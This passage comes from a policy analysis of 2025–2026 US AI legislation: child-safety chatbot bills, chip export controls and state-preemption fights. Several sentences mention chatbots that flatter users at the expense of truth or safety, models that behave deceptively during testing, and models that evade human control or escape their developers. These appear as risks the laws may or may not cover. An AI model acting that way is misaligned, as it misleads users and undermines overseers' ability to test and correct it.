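Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, compared both bills in May with the lawsuits that inspired them. Neither bill contained a duty of care or required companies to test chatbots for child safety before releasing them. The Raine complaint alleges that, before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI removed a protocol for automatically ending dangerous conversations. Nhando concluded that neither bill would have prevented this. The bills also would not have required OpenAI to act on any of the 377 messages its system flagged.

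The CHATBOT Act had improved somewhat by the time the Commerce Committee approved it in August. Cruz said it would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop their chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors, to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and, if a child's account was linked to a family account, to alert a parent. Nhando had listed a parental alert among the protections missing from the bill. Committees can therefore strengthen a child-safety bill as well as weaken it, though the changes here mostly gave parents another tool.

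Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act fared worse in the same meeting. It would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, restrict manipulative design and limit the use of minors' data to train AI models. The committee removed its private right of action, which would have let families sue, and weakened other provisions, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC had endorsed the bill in March and kept supporting it.

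Senators also argued about how long a chatbot could remember a child's conversations. Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer period, since a tutor that remembers a student's mistakes is more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought unlimited memory was a risk to children whatever their parents chose. The disagreement is reasonable, but letting parents decide also makes it easy to replace a limit on companies with an app setting.

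The committee also approved a bill on AI toys that would order a study and an action plan. At least six parts of the KIDS Act do little more than commission studies, reports or educational materials. This is close to the treatment Schneider and Ingram predicted for children.

### California's two chatbot bills

On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on children and companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064. Both bills had sympathetic victims and Democratic sponsors. Child advocates argued that AB 1064 would protect children better than SB 243, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*, but the technology industry fought it hard.

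| Subject | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Access by minors | Allowed | Allowed only if the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of specified harms |
| Disclosure | Users learn that they are talking to AI; known minors get a reminder every three hours | No comparable rule |
| Self-harm | Operators publish a prevention protocol and refer users to crisis services | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage it |
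| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably produce it |
| Flattery | No rule | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably put a child's approval above facts or safety |
| Lawsuits | People injured by a violation can sue | Harmed children and their parents can sue, and the attorney general can seek penalties |

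An operator can comply with SB 243 by adding notices, filters and a crisis protocol to almost any model. AB 1064 would have required the operator to know what the model was capable of before a child used it, which in practice means testing it. The bill's rule on flattery covered chatbots that tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their safety, which is usually behavior the developer didn't intend. Although AB 1064 never used the word "misalignment", it came closer to regulating it than any other bill discussed here.

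Newsom said he feared the bill would end up banning minors from chatbots altogether. This is a serious objection, and the rule's strictness made it easy to raise. No developer can show that a language model will never encourage anything on the list, although the word "foreseeably" might have given courts some flexibility.

Before SB 243 reached Newsom, amendments removed a ban on reward features that encourage excessive use and a requirement for regular third-party audits. The amended bill kept the right to sue.

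AB 1064's supporters then proposed a ballot measure, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the sponsors of the two 2025 bills, Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, worked together on a new bill, SB 1119. It passed its last votes on August 31, 2026, and Newsom signed it in September. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sorts chatbot provisions into 19 types. It lists 15 of them in an earlier version of SB 1119 and four in SB 243.

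This is decent evidence for Max Tegmark's plan to start with a winnable children's law and build on it. California widened its list of protections for children in only a year, but it didn't extend them to dangers unrelated to children, which is the harder part of the plan.

### State chatbot laws

Gluck and Fryc count 16 chatbot laws enacted in 15 states before SB 1119, five in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Other counts are lower because they include only laws on companion chatbots or stop in June. The tracker lists 98 bills introduced across 34 states.

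The laws spread quickly partly because states copied a modest template. In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers who advise on AI, describe the 12 laws passed by June, counting Hawaii's, as "more alike than they are different". Most require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a plan for users who mention suicide, and keep sexual content away from minors. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that state laws differ mainly in details, such as whether reminders must come every hour or every three hours and whether companies must check ages.

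Even a template like this can fail. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June.

States have been more willing than Congress to let people sue. In *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, the law firm Orrick (2026) warns companies about statutory damages and possible class actions. A company that forgets a required reminder could owe money to many users, so its lawyers may care a great deal about these lawsuits. The lawsuits give the company less reason to worry about a dangerous behavior that the statute doesn't mention.

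### The right to sue in the defense bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wrote legislation to expand liability by letting more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly aided the abuse. It would also penalize some platforms for failing to report child pornography. Senators included the legislation in a manager's amendment, a package of changes, to their must-pass defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that advocates saw this as a chance to get it enacted before the end of the year.

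Including recklessness would be a significant change, since FOSTA's sponsors agreed in late 2017 that platforms would be liable for assisting trafficking only if they acted knowingly. A company can be reckless if it ignores an obvious risk, so companies would find it harder to avoid liability by not looking for problems.

This year's defense bill is less certain to pass than usual. The House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill. Congress was still negotiating on December 3, so the exploitation provision was not yet law (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

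Even if it is enacted, companies may still be able to keep families out of court. Hawley complained at a November hearing that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, holds victims to agreements that require private arbitration. He and Durbin have introduced a separate bill to ban such agreements when a minor is harmed online. The DEFIANCE Act, which covers lawsuits over sexual deepfakes, had passed the Senate, but the House had not yet taken it up.

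### Which provisions lasted

The table compares the main proposals. "Absent" means that the version described didn't contain the measure.

| Proposal | Disclosure, parental controls or limits for minors | Duty of care | Private lawsuits | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA, Senate committee text | Kept | Kept | Absent | Absent |
| KIDS Act, passed by the House | Kept | Removed; "reasonable policies" instead | Absent | Absent |
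| Houchin's under-16 bill | Ban weakened to parental consent for data use | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| GUARD Act | Kept | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Included, later strengthened | Absent | Included | Absent |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Kept, with some provisions weakened | Absent | Removed | Absent |
| SB 243, signed | Kept, but lost limits on reward features | Absent | Kept | Absent |
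| AB 1064, vetoed | Vetoed | Vetoed, in the form of a rule on foreseeable harms | Vetoed | Vetoed, though only implied |

Disclosure requirements and parental controls survived almost everywhere. The main exception was a KIDS Act requirement for verifiable parental consent to certain safeguards and tools, which negotiators dropped in June. These measures are cheap and leave the final decision to parents, so they are hard for either party to oppose.

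Legislators sometimes keep liability in child-safety bills. The Youth AI Privacy Act lost its right to sue, but SB 243 kept one, and Cruz, who is skeptical of regulation, put one in his own bill. As Nhando describes the April text, people could claim actual damages or up to $5,000 for each violation. Legislators seem more willing to allow lawsuits when a company has broken a specific rule, or has knowingly or recklessly helped a criminal. They seem more reluctant to create a general duty to make a product safe, since nobody can say in advance exactly what that duty requires. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only a few bills, most of them unfinished.

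Some bills kept outside audits and others lost them. KOSA, as the Senate passed it in 2024, required large platforms to publish an annual report on risks to minors based on an independent audit. The House rejected a duty of care but kept a third-party audit in the KIDS Act, while California removed an audit requirement from SB 243. The KIDS Act's auditors would check compliance with that act, which has no duty of care, and an audit of a weak rule burdens a company much less than an audit of a strong one.

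### Rules for the product and rules for the model

Almost all of these duties apply to a chatbot or platform that a child can already use. The Youth AI Privacy Act would affect how companies build models, because it restricts training on minors' data. But a developer could follow that rule and still train a model that behaves deceptively during testing. Some state bills do require testing, and AB 1064 would have made it hard to avoid, but developers would be testing for harms to users, mostly young ones.

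The best counterexample is another California law from October 2025, AB 316. It prevents anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced it as part of a package to protect children, but the law covers victims of any age. It is also directly relevant to misalignment, since a developer who lost control of a model might make that argument. Still, AB 316 only removes a defense, so someone must first be harmed and have another legal ground for suing.

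Most state chatbot laws also exempt developer tools and companies' internal systems, according to MultiState. That makes sense for laws about teenagers who confide in chatbots, because teenagers don't use those systems. But internal systems are where a developer would probably first catch a model deceiving its testers.

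## What national-competition laws have carried

Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, had wanted the federal government to help pay for education for years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Many members of Congress distrusted federal involvement in schools. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, proposed calling the next bill a defense measure and came up with a title he later called "God-awful". Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year of Sputnik. It provided about $1 billion for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. As a condition of the aid, students had to swear loyalty and sign a statement that they didn't support groups seeking to overthrow the government. Industry could expect better-trained engineers and took on almost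 no new duties.

The main national-competition laws since 2018 have also provided funding and created institutions. Unlike the 1958 Act, they control what foreigners may buy, own or use.

| Law | Bill that carried it | Final House vote | Final Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act and Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (2018) | Defense act for fiscal 2019 | 359–54 | 87–10 |
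| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Defense act for fiscal 2021, over a veto | 322–87 | 81–13 |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Its own bill | 243–187 | 64–33 |
| Law forcing TikTok's sale (2024) | Foreign-aid package | 360–58 | 79–18 |
| AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act (2025) | The same act | 312–112 | 77–20 |

Only the CHIPS vote was mainly about competition policy, and it was the closest. House Republican leaders urged their members to oppose the bill after Senate Democrats announced a separate deal on taxes and climate. Members had plenty of other reasons to vote for the defense and foreign-aid bills.

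### Foreign investors and American joint ventures

The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also required the department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison. The second 2018 law, known as FIRRMA, strengthened a federal committee that reviews foreign investments and can recommend that the president block them. The committee can now examine even a minority stake in an American company that makes critical technology or holds sensitive personal data. The House had passed FIRRMA as a separate bill, 400 to 2, before negotiators added it to the defense bill.

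Senator John Cornyn's original version would also have let the committee review some joint ventures in which American companies shared technology with partners abroad. IBM and other large companies objected that this would put much of their ordinary foreign business under review, so Congress took the provision out and left such transfers to export controls.

Members of Congress repeatedly tried to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. An attempt in 2022 failed. In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for an amendment that only required investors to notify the government, but it didn't survive negotiations with the House. Congress finally enacted restrictions in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, counted them among the measures that would "position America for the long run against China", according to Fox Business'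 *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'*. So it took about eight years to enact a duty on American investors under this frame, even though the duty was about China and had overwhelming support in at least one Senate vote.

### Grants and their conditions

President Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. The AI provisions had little to do with the dispute. They set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, authorized money for research institutes, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks.

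The statute describes NIST's framework as "voluntary", so a company that ignores it breaks no federal rule. Colorado and Texas later passed AI laws that give companies a legal defense if they follow the framework. This is modest evidence that lawmakers can build on a weak first law.

The CHIPS and Science Act was stricter, because it set binding conditions for American companies that accepted part of its $39 billion in grants to semiconductor manufacturers. Recipients must agree not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China or other "countries of concern" for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant if they break the agreement. They also may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks.

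A company can avoid the conditions on CHIPS grants by declining the money, and none of them concerns how anyone uses the chips. Congress could attach safety audits to a future subsidy in the same way, but frontier developers might decline it because they raise most of their money from private investors. Chipmakers, by contrast, lobbied for the CHIPS grants because they wanted help building very expensive factories.

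### TikTok in Montana and in Washington

Montana's legislature banned TikTok in 2023. In the law's preamble, legislators accused the app of gathering Americans' data for China and of showing minors dangerous stunts, such as cooking chicken in cold medicine. TikTok and any app store that offered it would have faced fines of $10,000 a day for each violation.

A federal judge, Donald Molloy, blocked the law in November 2023, a month before it would have taken effect. He found that it probably restricted more speech than the First Amendment allows, even under intermediate scrutiny. He also thought the legislature cared more about China's role in TikTok than about protecting Montana's consumers. That mattered because states normally handle consumer protection, but foreign policy belongs to the federal government.

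The following spring, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill on TikTok 50 to 0, two days after its introduction. A revised version became law seven weeks after the bill was introduced. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving it risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

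In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and relied only on the danger that China could collect data about 170 million Americans. Because that danger doesn't depend on what anyone says in a video, they could treat the law as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government also argued that China might manipulate what users see, but that danger would have been much harder to separate from speech.

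The national-security rationale also affected how much evidence the government needed. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the data in the way officials feared. The justices deferred to Congress and the executive on that forecast, in an area where courts usually think they know less than the government. Montana couldn't claim the same deference. But the comparison is imperfect, because a lower court decided the Montana case first, with less evidence in the record, and the Supreme Court might have ruled more favorably for Montana too.

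The Court's deference may encourage drafters of catastrophic-risk laws, who also ask courts to accept a danger before the feared harm has happened. They should be careful about relying on it, because the Court tied its reasoning to a foreign adversary's control of TikTok. An American developer could point out that no foreign adversary controls it.

The federal law also did not address most of what parents dislike about TikTok. It restricted who could own the app, but its new owners may still show 14-year-olds the same videos. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement before a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026.

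### What the fiscal 2026 defense act kept

The defense act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, is the most comprehensive yet on AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Most of its AI provisions concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. The act bars the department from using systems made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, and requires a common method for assessing the AI models the department uses.

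It also told the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study systems more advanced than any the department now has, including possible artificial general intelligence, work out how to adopt and govern them, and assess adversaries' progress. Congress has rarely told officials to think about AI much more capable than today's, and this mandate might lead them to study loss of control. But the committee's role is to advise the Pentagon, and it can't inspect a developer's unreleased model or order changes to one. It expires at the end of 2027.

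The most useful provision for AI safety advocates is probably the requirement that the Pentagon write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The standards must cover theft, tampering and insider threats. This enacts one of the eight safety measures in a limited form. As with the CHIPS grants, a company accepts the duty in exchange for federal money.

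### What it dropped

The GAIN AI Act would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered it as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, and the Congressional Record (2025) shows they filed it under the heading of export controls. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that a chipmaker would have had to fill outstanding US orders first and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment".

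In October 2025 the Senate passed the amendment in a package of supposedly noncontroversial changes. Negotiators dropped it from the final act after the White House and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). The negotiators also left out a proposal to override state AI laws, although its supporters often cited competition with China.

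Nvidia and the White House could oppose a bill about beating China because they had a different plan for doing so. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, argued that selling American chips to China would keep its developers dependent on them, while a ban would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. As Khawam explains, the new rule capped shipments at half of a chip's US sales, which would still allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips.

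### The second attempt on chips

The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded to the January rule within days by voting 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which treats advanced chips rather like weapons. A social media campaign against the bill had begun shortly before the vote. Around a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar criticisms over two days, and two of them made the same typo, writing "AI" with a lowercase L instead of an I. Nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did.

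Supporters then combined the bill with two others, and senators planned to add all three to the manager's amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others about as powerful, to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. An earlier draft had said two years.
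- The Chip Security Act would require ways of tracking advanced chips abroad, so that officials could detect smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips.

For somewhat weaker chips, the committee's version of AI OVERWATCH required the government to notify Congress 30 days before approving an export, so that Congress could vote to block it. This power to block exports would matter much less than the outright ban on the most powerful chips. Khawam notes that Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for about 50 years, and that members have introduced some 300 resolutions under it without stopping a sale, mainly because a president can veto them.

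Under any of the three bills, a Chinese company could still rent a chip in a Malaysian data center unless the bill also covered remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access too. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that similar language, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports, has since been added to the AI OVERWATCH text.

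The House passed its defense bill in July without the three-bill package. In the Senate, Democrats blocked that chamber's version over the Iran war. The motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), so senators never voted on the manager's amendment.

Congressional leaders instead negotiated a final text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time on December 3. Scott's support mattered because his Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it. As of December 4, negotiators hadn't released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.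 The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval.

### Why the chip bills got further in 2026

The sponsors changed their framing very little between the two attempts. Banks defended GAIN as putting America first, and *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from his office, presented AI OVERWATCH as part of "an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party". Nvidia's position had changed much more. By December 2026 it had stopped selling H200 chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there, so a ban would cost it less. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting its chips into China. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting GAIN and now said it supported the legislation.

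This fits the skeptics' account of lobbying fairly well. The frame won support from the Senate in 2025 and from all but two of the voting members of a House committee in January 2026, but it wasn't enough to save GAIN when a few negotiators settled the final text and the White House sided with the company. The 2026 bills also had some industry support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and AI developers, unlike chipmakers, compete directly with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

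Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, still wants the bills left out of the NDAA. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argues that Congress can protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bills in almost the same terms. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco welcomed the package on the group's behalf as protecting "America's competitive edge in AI".

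Warren's argument shows why the national-competition frame attracts such broad support for chip controls. At the December hearing, she said she would fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress, but added that Americans agreed on keeping the technology from China's military "no matter your view of AI regulation generally" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A senator who opposes safety rules can therefore support chip controls without changing position on those rules.

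Scott went further than competition with China required when he asked whether the government could trust "supposedly American companies" with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Schneider and Ingram's theory predicts that lawmakers will treat American technology companies gently under a competition frame. Nvidia lost some of that protection once senators suspected it of helping China. An AI developer might similarly lose it if a foreign government stole its best model.

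### American developers and national-security powers

On national-competition grounds, Congress has voted mostly for controls on foreigners, subsidies and some government testing, rather than binding safety duties on American developers. Export controls do bind American companies, and the Chip Security Act would place new requirements on Nvidia, but these rules mostly govern whom a company may sell to or invest in. A developer could obey all of them and still release a model it had never tested for deception.

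Presidents have used older national-security laws more aggressively. President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make American developers of the most powerful models report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. Its description of dangerous models included those that might evade human control through deception, so the reporting duty covered misalignment directly. The order dealt with civil rights, jobs and safety as well as security, so it wasn't a pure example of a competition frame. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

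In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department also issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

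The Anthropic order is the strongest counter-example, because blocking a model is the most forceful of the eight safety measures and the government did it to an American company. Export law can block a model even for Americans, partly because a company with millions of users can't easily tell which of them are foreigners, so a control on foreign access may leave it little choice but to withdraw the model from everyone.

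Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers over exports in 2018, when members were worried about China acquiring American technology, but it never voted to let officials block unsafe models. The powers don't require developers to run particular safety tests or give the public a standard for judging whether the department was right to act. They also depend on someone outside the country, or a foreign national inside it, getting access, so they may not cover a model that turns dangerous while only a company's American staff are using it. They are a poor substitute for a lasting duty, because the department can end a restriction as abruptly as it imposed it.

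A few senators have proposed more regular obligations. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose title frames it as a competition bill, would have had federal officials review frontier models for catastrophic risks. In October 2026 a bipartisan group proposed that the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That bill would cover models already in use and pair the reports with voluntary guidance. It could be a counterexample if Congress enacts it, though a developer could still avoid the reports by not selling to the Pentagon.

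Banks and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, chose instead to permit developers to share information about dangerous models, which competing companies may hesitate to do for fear of breaking antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The amendment that Schiff and Banks filed is headed "Collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks" in the Congressional Record. An exemption like this could help a developer warn its competitors about a failure in its own model, but wouldn't require it to do so.

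## How preemption bargains treat child-safety and catastrophic-risk rules

Competition with China is also the main argument for stopping states from regulating AI. Since 2025 the White House and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws, and each time they had to decide which laws to leave alone. Those decisions are good evidence on whether one frame succeeds at another's expense, because the same people decided how to treat child-safety and catastrophic-risk rules in the same text.

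### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. This helped it comply with the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills. The Senate parliamentarian accepted his version, according to Inside Privacy, but legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

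Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, also opposed the moratorium. She wrote that it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", as quoted in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

Marsha Blackburn objected too, and just before the vote she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on certain subjects, including child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The last item would help Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations. But the exemption covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Reason.

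This condition made it unclear how much the exemption would still protect. The Institute for Law and AI warned that it would cause lawsuits and fail to shield the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, disagreed. If a state had required chatbots to remind teenagers every three hours that they weren't talking to a person, a company could have called that an undue burden, and nobody would have known whether it was one until a court ruled. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes a second vague test, under which a state law also had to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

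Catastrophic risk wasn't on the list of exempt subjects. Laws about it usually apply only to AI developers, so they would probably not have qualified as generally applicable either.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the "pragmatic compromise" on the morning of June 30, but Blackburn then rejected it as "not acceptable", CFO Dive reported. Maria Cantwell said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The two senators offered an amendment that read only "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records.

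That margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so Blackburn needed only three other Republicans to win. Once the deal had collapsed and the moratorium was about to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. He still said that his deal had "protected kids" and blamed "outside interests" for its failure, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

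### How the vote protected other state laws

Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, named three state laws she was glad to have saved, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. One is the ELVIS Act. An Arkansas law covers AI copyright infringement and sexually explicit images of real people, including children, and a North Dakota law bans the use of robots and drones to stalk people.

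But the amendment removed the whole section, so it protected state laws on every subject. Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk. Under Cruz's version of the moratorium, the state might have had to choose between that law and some of its broadband money. This is nearly the opposite of crowding out. Senators worried about children and musicians preserved the states' freedom to regulate models that might escape their developers' control, though they probably weren't thinking much about such models.

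Concerns other than child safety also contributed to the AI moratorium's defeat. Blackburn gave creators about as much space as children in her article, and the governors had an interest in defending their own authority. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

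Blackburn's support for state laws was also conditional. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement from her office, she said Congress couldn't block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. In her article she added the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorized digital copies of people. She was willing to override state laws in return for federal ones, but the ones she named didn't include rules for frontier developers.

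### The exemption in the December 2025 order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. Negotiators left it out of that year's defense act. On December 11, President Trump then signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

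Trump's argument in the order was mostly about competition. He wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. He also told two advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules.

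Section 8 limits that draft by barring the advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on "child safety protections", data center infrastructure, or a state government's own use of AI. The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, though the advisers could have added it because the list ends with "other topics as shall be determined".

Other sections of the order seem likely to affect catastrophic-risk laws in particular. The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information". The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53's main duties, publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, are both forms of compelled disclosure. But the order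 doesn't name SB 53, and its only specific example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

The exemption for children applies only to the proposed legislation. Section 8 does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's chatbot law, or the Commerce Department from counting such a law as onerous.

The administration also opposed at least one state bill on frontier AI from its own party. In a letter, the White House called a bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, "unfixable", and the bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026. Fiefia went on to unseat a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

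### The White House framework of March 2026

The advisers' work became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of recommendations to Congress that start with protecting children. It recommends that Congress give parents better controls, require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, and make those services reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But it also recommends avoiding "open-ended liability", a phrase that could easily describe a duty of care.

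The framework also narrows the December order's exemption for child-safety laws. The order exempted state "child safety protections" in general, while the framework would preserve "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for AI companions might not qualify. But another part of the framework would preserve "particular laws to protect children", so a lawyer could argue for a broader reading.

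State rules on catastrophic risk would fare much worse. The White House wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. This ban would probably cover a requirement to test a model for deception before release. The White House also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law, which would weaken developers' liability under state law if, say, a terrorist used a model.

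The framework offers little to replace those rules. Federal security agencies would get enough technical expertise to understand frontier models and would plan for any national-security concerns, partly by consulting developers. The framework would not require developers to test or report anything. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so new duties would have to come from existing agencies or Congress.

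Congress hadn't turned the framework into law by early December 2026.

### Frontier duties in Blackburn's drafts

Blackburn released her own draft two days before the White House published its framework. She had worked on it with the White House and expected to keep negotiating, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The draft includes duties on frontier developers, though fewer than she had proposed three months earlier.

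In December 2025 her office had outlined the bill in a *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The bill would have required large frontier developers to write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have let their employees report critical safety incidents anonymously. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Companies trying to build artificial general intelligence would also have had to send annual progress reports to a new federal AI safety institute.

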